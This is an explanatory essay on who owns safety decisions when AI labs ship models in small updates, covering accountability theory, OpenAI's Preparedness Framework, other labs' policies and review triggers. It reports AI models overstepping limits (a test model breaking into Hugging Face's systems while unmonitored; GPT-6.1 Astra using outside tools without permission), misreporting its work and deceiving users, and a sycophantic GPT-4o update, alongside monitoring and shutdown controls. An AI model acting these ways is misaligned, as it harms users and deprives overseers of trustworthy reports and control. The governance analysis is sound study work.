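# Who owns safety decisions when AI labs release models in small steps

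## What it means to own a safety decision

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, keeps changing after its launch. Its developer retrains it, rewrites its instructions, switches functions on and off, and moves users from one version to the next, often under the same product name. Launches get the publicity, but much of what users encounter arrives in small steps between them.

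OpenAI, for example, put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it over the following year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update involved new training and often combined many minor adjustments that staff had first tested individually. If a user got harmful advice from GPT-4o in the spring of 2025, it might be unclear who had decided that the model was safe. The people who approved the 2024 launch had approved an earlier version, and the engineers behind each adjustment had vouched only for that adjustment. Someone may have reviewed and approved the updated model as a whole, or everyone may have assumed that someone else had.

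No published study appears to measure who owns safety decisions inside a leading AI lab. The evidence comes from the labs' own accounts, research in other kinds of organisation, and inference, and it matters which of these a claim rests on.

### Authority, information and a duty to answer

A safety decision is a choice to release, change, continue or withdraw something that affects how much harm a model may do. A company that leaves a model running while complaints come in has made a safety decision, even if no one met to discuss it. The owner of the decision is the person or body with the authority to say no, the information to judge, and the duty to answer for the result.

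The duty to answer is the least obvious of these. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's account, in which an actor is accountable when it has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to a "forum". The forum, which might be a government agency, an oversight committee or a journalist, can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose sanctions.

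An invented case shows how a safety decision can have no owner even when three people each have two of the three parts of ownership. A lab wants its chatbot to hedge less when people ask about medicines. The head of product can stop the change and will have to explain it if it goes wrong, but she sees only a dashboard showing that users prefer the new version. A tester has read the transcripts in which the model gets doses wrong, and his managers will come to him afterwards because his name is on the checklist, but he has no power to hold the release. A research director has read the same transcripts and can veto the change, but she lets it through and moves to another project, and no one will ever ask her about it.

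Researchers have named some of these mismatches. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe approving something without the capacity to understand it, which is the head of product's position. The tester's position resembles the "liability sink" that Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) discuss in *What's my role?*, a human operator who takes the blame for an AI system's outputs without having created them, and perhaps without understanding them. Ownership can also weaken while the organisation chart stays the same. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* gives the example of a clinician whose new imaging software brings a large increase in cases. The clinician is formally as responsible as before but has less chance to exercise the judgement that the responsibility assumes.

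Ryan and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "responsible": having a task as part of one's role, having caused an outcome, being legally liable for it, and deserving blame or praise. Ownership is closest to the first, because a lab can settle who owns a decision before anything goes wrong. Their method for checking roles includes three ways the assignment itself can fail: nobody has the task, two people have it, or the person who has it was never told.

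### How a change reaches users

OpenAI's 2025 post describes the route in some detail. It is OpenAI's own account of its process at the time, and the company announced changes to that process in the same post, so the process may differ at other labs and in later years.

A model first learns from a very large body of data, and post-training then shapes how it behaves. In OpenAI's version of post-training, staff train the model on example answers written by people or other models. The model then writes its own answers, which are scored by a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. We can infer that whoever sets the weight of user approval relative to safety has made a safety decision before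 any safety test begins.

An increment is one small change to a model or product, released on its own or bundled with others. OpenAI's staff often test many increments to the training process separately, then combine them into one candidate model and check it in several ways. Offline evaluations are fixed sets of test questions, run without live users. In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk to the model and judge how it feels. Safety evaluations mainly cover direct harm by malicious users, and these were launch-blocking, meaning that a failure stops the release until someone resolves it. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination (confident invention) and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. Models that might be at the frontier of capability get further checks for severe risks, such as help with bioweapons, and red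 teaming, in which people attack the model to find its faults. For big launches, the company also publishes a system card, its report on the safety testing.

OpenAI then runs an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others get the old one. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. If the results look good, OpenAI begins a staged rollout, releasing the change to a growing share of users with a chance to stop at each stage.

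The model can still change after release. Staff can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives the model before the user's message. They can use a feature flag to turn a function on or off for chosen users without releasing new code. They can also order a rollback, which returns users to an earlier version. In April 2025, OpenAI edited the prompt and then rolled back a GPT-4o update that had made the model too eager to please.

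That route contains at least seven places where someone's choice affects safety: setting the reward weights, bundling the increments, choosing which tests can block a release, interpreting the spot checks, interpreting the A/B test, widening the rollout and making later edits. The only roles OpenAI identifies in its account of these choices are the designers and expert testers who do the spot checks. Otherwise it writes "we" throughout. Each choice may well have had a clear owner, but a reader outside the company cannot tell.

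### The problem of many hands

The difficulty is older than AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called it the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He thought the two usual solutions, looking to the hierarchy for someone to blame and blaming the organisation collectively, both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person had caused and whether they had acted of their own will.

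Thompson returned to the subject in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), after the September 11 attacks, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the financial crisis. He writes that people are responsible for an outcome insofar as what they did or failed to do helped cause it, and they acted neither under compulsion nor in ignorance. Compulsion and ignorance are both common excuses in large organisations. Those who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, and those with the power may not have known, "though often they should have known".

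Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, describe the four levels at which she saw it arise. Companies produce software without any one person being responsible for all the development decisions. Different groups of engineers write the modules, and some modules come from outside the company. Programs depend on other programs. Hardware can fail in ways that are hard to tell from faults in the code. When something goes wrong, the most visible causes "do not converge with its locus of decision making". Machine learning involves still more people, because one group may define the task and choose the data, another may pick the training method, and a third may monitor the model once it is in use. A bias that enters with the data can grow at a later stage, where the people in charge never saw its source.

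Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think it is too quick to conclude that nobody is responsible for what a large group does, and they trace the error mainly to method. Thompson's later paper offers a practical version of the same caution. There may be no individual who caused the environmental harm from a massive oil spill, but it is easier to find someone who skipped the usual precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, hundreds of people contributed to a chatbot that harmed its users, but probably only a handful contributed to its release without a test for the harmful behaviour. Thompson concedes that even after everyone has received their share of blame, the damage can exceed anything those individuals did.

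### Diffusion of responsibility

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of deciding whom to hold responsible when many people contributed to a harm, while diffusion of responsibility is people's tendency to do less when others could also act. Either can occur without the other. Five reviewers may each wait for the rest to object, even in a process documented well enough that they are easy to identify afterwards. Or a hundred people may all do their jobs promptly and still produce a harm that nobody can trace to particular people.

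The classic evidence is an experiment by Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Students at New York University sat alone in rooms and talked over an intercom about college life. One of the voices, a recording, mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one. Of the students who thought no one else could hear it, 85% reported the seizure before the voice cut off, about two minutes in, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 people), so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

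The students who stayed put were still concerned. Many had trembling hands and, when the experimenter came in, asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané suggested that the presence of others spreads both the duty to help and the blame for not helping, and lets each person think that "somebody else must be doing something".

The victim's chance of getting help also depends on the number of listeners, since each one is another person who might act. If each of *n* listeners acts independently with probability *P*, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. Using the shares who had responded by the end of the seizure, this is 85% for one listener, 86% for two and 84% for five. But help comes later when there are more listeners. At 45 seconds, the chance of help was about even with one listener and zero with five.

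Later work supports both points. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) pooled 105 effects from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduces helping modestly (a standardised effect of −0.35), and by less when the situation is plainly dangerous. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) watched security footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander stepped in 90.9% of the time, and each additional bystander raised the odds of that. Crowds can therefore still help despite the bystander effect, which is probably strongest when a problem is slow and the warning signs are very ambiguous, such as a slight shift in a chatbot's tone.

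Studies of ordinary workplaces are closer to the case of a lab. For *The voice bystander effect* (2019), Hussain, Shu and colleagues studied teams at a Fortune 500 company and ran two experiments. They found that the more widely known a piece of information is among employees, the less responsible each one feels for taking it to a manager. Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) reports that the result held after they accounted for whether people felt safe to speak up and whether they thought doing so would help.

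Software engineers have tested a remedy at Meta, where someone who changes code can ask a whole team to review it instead of one person. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 12,500 code authors. For half of them, the system also assigned one individual, picked at random from the three most suitable reviewers. Time in review fell by 11.6%, with no significant change in how long reviewers spent looking at each change. The trial did not show whether the named reviewers caught more faults, let alone more dangerous ones.

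The presence of specialists may make matters worse. In *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest*, people were less willing to attempt a rescue when they had noticed someone more competent nearby. Darley and Latané saw no such difference when the other listener was supposedly a premedical student who occasionally worked in a hospital's emergency wards, but only five people were in that condition. Other engineers at a lab with a strong safety team might therefore be less inclined to raise a concern, though this is a guess by analogy that nobody seems to have checked.

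### Other explanations for a bad release

To show that a particular safety decision had no owner, one has to establish that no person or body had, at the same time, the authority to make it, the relevant information and the duty to answer for it. A harmful release is not enough to show this, because it has at least three other possible explanations.

The decision may have had a clear owner who chose badly. OpenAI described its decision to release the April 2025 update as "the wrong call", which suggests that somebody did decide, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* stresses that the company went ahead despite issues it had recognised. Evidence for this explanation would be a named person or committee that saw the warning and was free to refuse the release. If so, changing how responsibility was divided would not have helped much.

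Commercial pressure may also have overridden the owner, with someone who had a launch date to meet prevailing over the owner's objection. This explanation is hard to pin down, because if a chief executive can overrule the head of safety, then the head of safety never had the final authority, and the chief executive may have been the real owner. Establishing it requires a record of the objection and of who set it aside. An owner who stays quiet because they expect to lose the argument will leave almost no record.

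Or someone may have bypassed the process, by shipping a change without the required approval or by describing it so that no approval seemed necessary. In this case a written rule exists and a required step was skipped. But if the rule is vague about which changes it covers, the person may have acted on an honest reading of it, and the problem is then unclear ownership.

Telling individual fault from organisational defects takes more detail than most inquiries provide. Thompson complains that the official commission on the September 11 attacks blamed a "failure of imagination" and declined to judge individuals. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser, had accused the national security adviser of not taking the threat seriously. Clarke's office had also lost some of the direct access to the president it had under the previous administration. Thompson argues that nobody can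 say whether this was one official's dereliction or partly a defect in the organisation without knowing who decided what, and what else they could realistically have done.

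## Who formally decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for models that could help cause a catastrophe, reserves "all final decisions" on deployment for the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses. This gives one person formal authority, but owning the decision also requires the information to judge and a duty to answer for the result, which are harder to find in the documents. Other labs arrange the decision differently.

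### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI's framework covers a narrow set of risks. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Version 2, dated April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, at which a model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, at which it creates a new kind of danger. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

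Before a covered release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and it can ask for deeper research, such as red teaming by experts. If the model has crossed one, the group also gets a safeguards report that lists the ways the harm could occur, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stricter conditions.

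The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B of the framework defines as the CEO or a person the CEO designates. Leadership decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. A committee of the board can require reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse a decision "where necessary". The appendix does not require the board to approve a release in advance.

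The CEO or delegate therefore has the authority to say no. The advisory group provides the information, but OpenAI says leadership can decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". There is a reasonable case for this clause, because if the group could block a release by never finishing its review, it would have an unintended veto and it would be less clear who owned the decision. But the clause also lets the CEO approve a model without the assessment that the rest of the process exists to produce. That would be the mismatch Romanchuk and Bondar describe, in which someone approves what they lack the capacity to understand.

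The advisory group also depends on the person it advises. Leadership appoints its members and chair, and may renew the members' one-year terms. As with releases, the group recommends changes to the framework and leadership decides. So one person has the final say on the release, the choice of advisers and the rules, and the only check on that person that the appendix describes is the board. The group has the final say on a few matters. It approves the threat models, which are the company's descriptions of how a capability could lead to disaster, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

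OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the group and the group's reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, and for major deployments the company says it will publish its reasons for going ahead. An employee could therefore discover that leadership had released a model against the group's advice. But OpenAI doesn't promise in the framework to record why leadership rejected that advice. An investigator who suspected that leadership had overruled the group for commercial reasons could find the group's objection on record, but might not be able to find out who overruled it.

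OpenAI also does not identify the delegate in the appendix or explain whether the same person acts for every release. A chief executive is unlikely to study the evidence for each of a long series of updates, so someone else probably decides many of them. This need not weaken ownership if the delegation is explicit. If it is not, ownership could fail in any of the ways that Ryan and colleagues list, for example because the delegate was never told about the delegation.

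### A framework under revision

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* connects the announcement to two events. The company had concluded that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. During testing, another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

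The break-in shows how much can depend on a decision made before release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Leaving it unmonitored was a safety decision, and by his account the people involved lacked information more than authority. He did not identify who had judged monitoring unnecessary. OpenAI has since made a new form of monitoring mandatory when it uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its most capable models, which uses about 20% more computing. That decision now belongs to whoever imposed the rule rather than to individual teams.

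The new framework does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still applied the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It added that OpenAI was working on a framework to codify these practices.

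OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18 and sets out protections for models during research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, halts the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. A fast stop is useful only if someone on duty knows they are allowed to order it, which these technical rules cannot settle.

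Version 2 therefore appears to be the latest public statement of who decides, though practice inside the company may have changed since. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level, and that it would halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Astra reached that level while the update was apparently unfinished, so someone must have decided in the meantime what would count as adequate. Under Appendix B, the advisory group would have made a recommendation and the CEO or a delegate would have made the decision, but this is an inference from the rules.

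### What the law asks for

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European code. The directors of the Irish company oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. For more detail on how OpenAI governs deployment, the document refers back to Appendix B. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

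A regulator can therefore tell which company to write to, but to learn who approved a particular model, it would have to follow the reference to Appendix B and then ask whether the CEO or a delegate had acted. In the governance framework itself, OpenAI writes only that a model with acceptable remaining risk "may be approved", without naming an approver. It is much more specific about amendments to the framework. Seven people or bodies, including the head of safety systems and the general counsel, may propose one. The legal department runs the process, and material changes go before the Irish company's board and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

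The two frameworks also cover different risks. The governance framework includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, far below the threshold in the Preparedness Framework. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, whereas version 2 of the Preparedness Framework moved persuasion out of its scope. If testers found a new model unusually good at running influence campaigns, the governance framework would apply, but the advisory group's duties in Appendix B concern biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. The CEO could still refuse to release the model, but it is less clear who would be responsible for bringing the CEO the evidence.

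The European code sets stricter requirements for roles. Under its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, companies that sign commit to defining clear responsibilities for systemic risk at every level of the organisation and to giving the people responsible adequate resources. The code distinguishes four jobs. Oversight means supervising how the company handles systemic risk, and might belong to a board committee. Ownership means managing the risk itself, and might belong to the head of research or of product. Support and monitoring goes to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run the activities that create the risk. Assurance means checking that the arrangement works, as an internal auditor would.

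The code's "owner" is thus an executive whose own work produces the danger. That executive can change the product and cannot dismiss safety as another department's problem, but has a conflict of interest, which the separate monitoring job is meant to offset. In the invented case of the chatbot that gives advice on medicines, the head of product saw only a dashboard. The code would give her a colleague whose job includes monitoring the risk, but it alone would not guarantee that the colleague's warning reached her before the change went live, or that she would heed it.

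OpenAI describes its governance framework as the public summary of a fuller safety and security framework under the code. The fuller text may name the people who hold each of these jobs, in which case regulators could know more than the public about who owns safety decisions at OpenAI.

### Roles at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic used to leave the final decision to its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy it adopted in October 2024, these two decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. If they chose to deploy, they first had to share the decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could elect some of the directors. Company executives had the final say under both this policy and OpenAI's version 2, but Anthropic's safety officer helped make the decision instead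 of only advising on it, and the company had to tell the board before the release.

Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, so the 2024 roles are best read as history. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety criticised the decision to drop the commitments, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A fixed commitment to pause settles part of a release decision in advance, because the company has stated the conditions under which it will stop. Without one, more depends on who is in charge at the time and what they think of the evidence.

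Google DeepMind has relied on committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, since updated, required a response plan for any model that reached an alert threshold, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to approve the plan. The framework listed three councils as examples, joined by "and/or". A council can own a decision if everyone knows which council it is, but the public text gave no fixed rule, so an outsider cannot tell whether one council's approval would be enough.

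In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI said it intended to appoint a "risk owner" for each of several areas, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyber and loss of control. If the cyber owner is satisfied with a model but the loss-of-control owner is not, someone still has to decide whether to release it, and that person owns the release whatever their title.

Numerical thresholds can also move part of the decision earlier. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies and noted that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, put much more weight on quantitative benchmarks than most of the others. If a company would in fact withhold a model that scored above a set number, whoever chose the benchmark and the number made much of the decision months earlier. Thresholds that require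 judgement, like OpenAI's, leave more of the decision to the people who read the results.

### Two decisions to hold back

This account relies entirely on what companies have written about themselves. The best public test of whether anyone can use the authority is a case where a company wanted to release a model but did not.

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be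 unsafe.

The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, so withholding it meant giving up those improvements. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, and Zeff both describe the release as cancelled. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls it a delay. Either way, concerns from inside the company stopped a launch that was days or weeks away.

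This cancellation is evidence against the idea that nobody owns safety decisions at a large lab. A release can go ahead because everyone assumes that someone else has checked it, but cancelling one takes a person or body willing to act and with the authority to make the decision hold. The researchers who raised the problem did not behave like the employees in Hussain and colleagues' studies, who felt less responsible for passing on what their colleagues already knew.

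The case is weaker evidence about who owned the decision. The reports attribute the decision to OpenAI and the reasons to Jain. Jain may have made the decision as a delegate of Sam Altman, the CEO, or may have been explaining Altman's decision. It is also not certain that the company used the process in Appendix B. Deception and acting without permission are not tracked capabilities in their own right, but version 2 requires safeguards against a misaligned model when a system with High cyber capability is in large-scale internal use. The concerns could have reached the advisory group that way. The model could just as well have failed a separate alignment standard with a different owner.

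On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted this. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into AI capabilities.

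Amodei's announcement fits the view that a company's top leaders own safety decisions, though a chief executive usually announces major decisions regardless of who made them. Anthropic had given up its unilateral commitments to pause nine months earlier, so its leaders probably paused at their own discretion. If so, they had the authority to pause and were willing to use it, and they can also end the pause. Someone will have to judge whether the condition "until the filters improve" has been met, and that safety decision will be at least as important as the pause.

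Both cases concern frontier models, which get senior attention because they are rare and expensive. They are good evidence that someone still owns safety decisions for the largest releases, but we can learn little from them about smaller changes, such as a routine edit to a system prompt. Public cases are also a biased sample, because a company has good reasons to announce a cautious decision and fewer reasons to publicise its weekly approvals.

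### Who has to answer afterwards

Some critics objected to OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra because of who made it. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits the company for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Concentrating ownership inside a lab does not answer this objection and may strengthen it, because the public depends more on the people who decide when there are fewer of them.

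In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed OpenAI's decision to withhold the model but wanted a way to determine how companies make such choices, and independent oversight of them. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, agreed with the decision in the same collection, but noted that the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm, which left outsiders unable to check OpenAI's reasoning.

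OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate the alignment of the company's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. This could make it harder for OpenAI to give a misleading account of a decision. It does not obviously change who decides, which under Appendix B is still the CEO or delegate.

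Government investigators can compel answers. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

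This is close to the enforceable duty to explain oneself that Bovens had in mind. A company can answer a request for documents with policies written in terms of "we". An executive who testifies can be asked what they personally knew, what they approved and whom they asked, the details Thompson found missing from the inquiry into the September 11 attacks. But the commission is investigating unfair or deceptive practices, and a company can make a reckless decision without deceiving its customers.

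The demands also show whom the government expects to answer, which may not be whoever made the decision. Senior executives are the natural people to call, because they speak for the company and have power over most of what it does. But when a company changes its products constantly, someone several levels below them may have made the relevant choice. An executive could then have to account under oath for an update that nobody had sent to senior management for approval.

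## Which updates receive a formal safety review

A chief executive can refuse only the updates sent to them for a decision, and a lab that changes its models every few weeks is unlikely to send every one. The lab needs a rule for which updates must have a formal review (the assessment its safety framework requires before certain releases) and which can be released on the judgement of the people who built them. Writing that rule and applying it to a particular update are both safety decisions.

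The break-in at Hugging Face shows what can happen when such a line is in the wrong place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every run in which a model used tools, so the model that escaped was not monitored. The monitoring staff may have followed the rule fully. If so, the mistake belonged to whoever had decided which runs were risky enough to monitor.

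### OpenAI's coverage rule

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address (Section 3.2). Examples include every frontier model meant for external release and any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only staff will use it. Another example is a significant change in how the company offers an existing model, such as letting customers download it, if the change makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable.

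The fourth example matters most for small steps. It covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Under footnote 6, if OpenAI has found that a model does not cross the High threshold, versions that it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from that model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

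The presumption is sensible for two of those three methods. Quantizing a model means storing its numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run, and this tends to make the model slightly worse. A distilled model is usually weaker than the one it imitates. The presumption is harder to justify for fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. OpenAI writes elsewhere in the same document that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, and gives this as a reason it can release better models more often. A small amount of extra training is therefore weak evidence that a model's capabilities have changed only slightly.

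The word "unexpectedly" is also odd because, read literally, it excludes a large increase that the developers predicted. The broad test would probably still cover that increase, but an engineer who read only the example might conclude that a predicted improvement needs no review.

The presumption matters less for OpenAI's strongest models than it did in 2025. GPT-6 Astra still had its Critical rating when it was released on September 3, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), so models derived from it fall outside the footnote. The broad test has a different weakness at the Critical level, because the framework has no higher threshold. An update that made Astra much better at hacking would reach no new threshold, and a safeguards report for Critical cyber risk should already exist. OpenAI could still treat the update as a new frontier model or decide that the old report no longer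 applied, but it is less clear that the broad test would require it to do either.

This wording dates from April 2025 and still appears to be in force. OpenAI gave no new wording on coverage when it announced its rewrite of the framework. The *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on November 17, 2026, still used version 2's three risk categories and its High and Critical levels.

### Testing an update to find out whether it needs testing

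Section 3.3 of the framework requires OpenAI to run its automated capability tests on every covered model. But an incremental update is covered only if its capability has jumped unexpectedly, and those tests are the main way to find out whether it has.

Some other sign therefore has to come first, such as a forecast, a benchmark that the product team runs anyway, or an engineer's remark that the new version seems strangely good at finding bugs. In its framework, OpenAI does not assign anyone to look for these signs in each update.

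The company presents its automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, as a response to more frequent releases, with occasional slower, deeper studies to check that the tests still work. This is a partial answer. If staff ran the automated tests on every candidate model before deciding whether the framework covered it, there would be no circularity. They may well do this, but the framework does not require it.

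Running automated tests properly takes more work than the name suggests. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they require the highest settings, the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and a version of the model that almost never refuses, which staff may have to build separately. A quick run on the ordinary version, which declines to write malware, could give a very capable model a low score.

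OpenAI treats any one-off test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, objects that such tests are meant to find an upper bound, which requires a safety buffer that the framework does not mention. In the later Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI does mention "appropriate safety margins" and says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. This is a cautious way to interpret test results, but it helps only when a model has been tested.

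The other possible solution is the Safety Advisory Group's power to rule on unclear cases. But someone has to consider the case unclear and refer it, and an engineer who believes an update is routine has no reason to do so. In practice, the person who prepares such an update for release decides whether it is covered, perhaps without realising it.

The critique is fairly positive about the framework's scope, including its coverage of all frontier models and of significant agents used only by staff. It is much more doubtful about enforcement, and predicts that neither the advisory group nor the board could stop a release by objecting to it. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against this, since internal concerns did stop that launch, though perhaps not through the advisory group. Even if the advisory group could stop any release it objected to, it could not object to updates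 it never saw.

### Five updates that add up

Suppose a lab has fully reviewed a model that solves 40% of a set of hacking exercises. The lab has decided that a score of 70% would call for a much closer look. Its staff count an update as significant, and send it for review, if it raises the score by at least ten points over the version before. They then release five updates, one a month. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that someone runs the exercises every time and that the scores are exact, which real scores are not.)

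| Update | Score | Change from previous version | Change from last reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | +7 | +7 |
| 2 | 53% | +6 | +13 |
| 3 | 61% | +8 | +21 |
| 4 | 67% | +6 | +27 |
| 5 | 74% | +7 | +34 |

No update gains ten points, so nobody sends any of them for review, although a single update from 40% to 74% would have gone to review. The fifth update takes the model past 70%, but the people releasing it can truthfully report that it is only a little better than the fourth.

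The lab could instead compare each version with the last one it reviewed. The second update, at 53%, would then trigger a review and become the new baseline. The fourth, at 67%, would trigger another, but the fifth would pass 70% without one because it is only seven points above the fourth. The lab therefore also needs a rule about levels, for instance that any version above 60% gets a review however small the latest increase.

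OpenAI's broad test is closer to a rule about levels, since it concerns the chance of reaching a threshold. Someone who knew the running score would see that the fifth update had a very plausible chance of reaching it. OpenAI's example about incremental updates is a rule about increases, and OpenAI does not specify the baseline. Footnote 6 refers to models derived from one "previously determined" not to be High. A strict reader could argue that this covers only the first update, because nobody made any determination about the version the second was derived from, but a busy reader would probably apply it to all five.

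Large changes can happen quickly within one product series. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, a type of hacking contest, in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The second is a specialised coding model, so the rise did not come from a series of equal updates to one chatbot. The rise is also not evidence of a skipped review, since OpenAI supplied the scores. The company said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High level for cybersecurity. Under that policy, nobody has to find an increase in capability before testing starts on anything OpenAI calls a new model.

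The monitoring rule that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face break-in also avoids the problem of the moving baseline. It covers models at least as capable as Sol, an OpenAI model. Because that threshold is fixed, dividing a large improvement into five small steps does not exempt a model that reaches Sol's level. However, the rule applies only to monitoring during development and does not determine which updates go to the advisory group.

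### Triggers based on time

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to test for dangerous capabilities at set intervals, whether or not anyone had noticed a jump. Tests were due after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the amount of computation in training with improvements in method. They were also due every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

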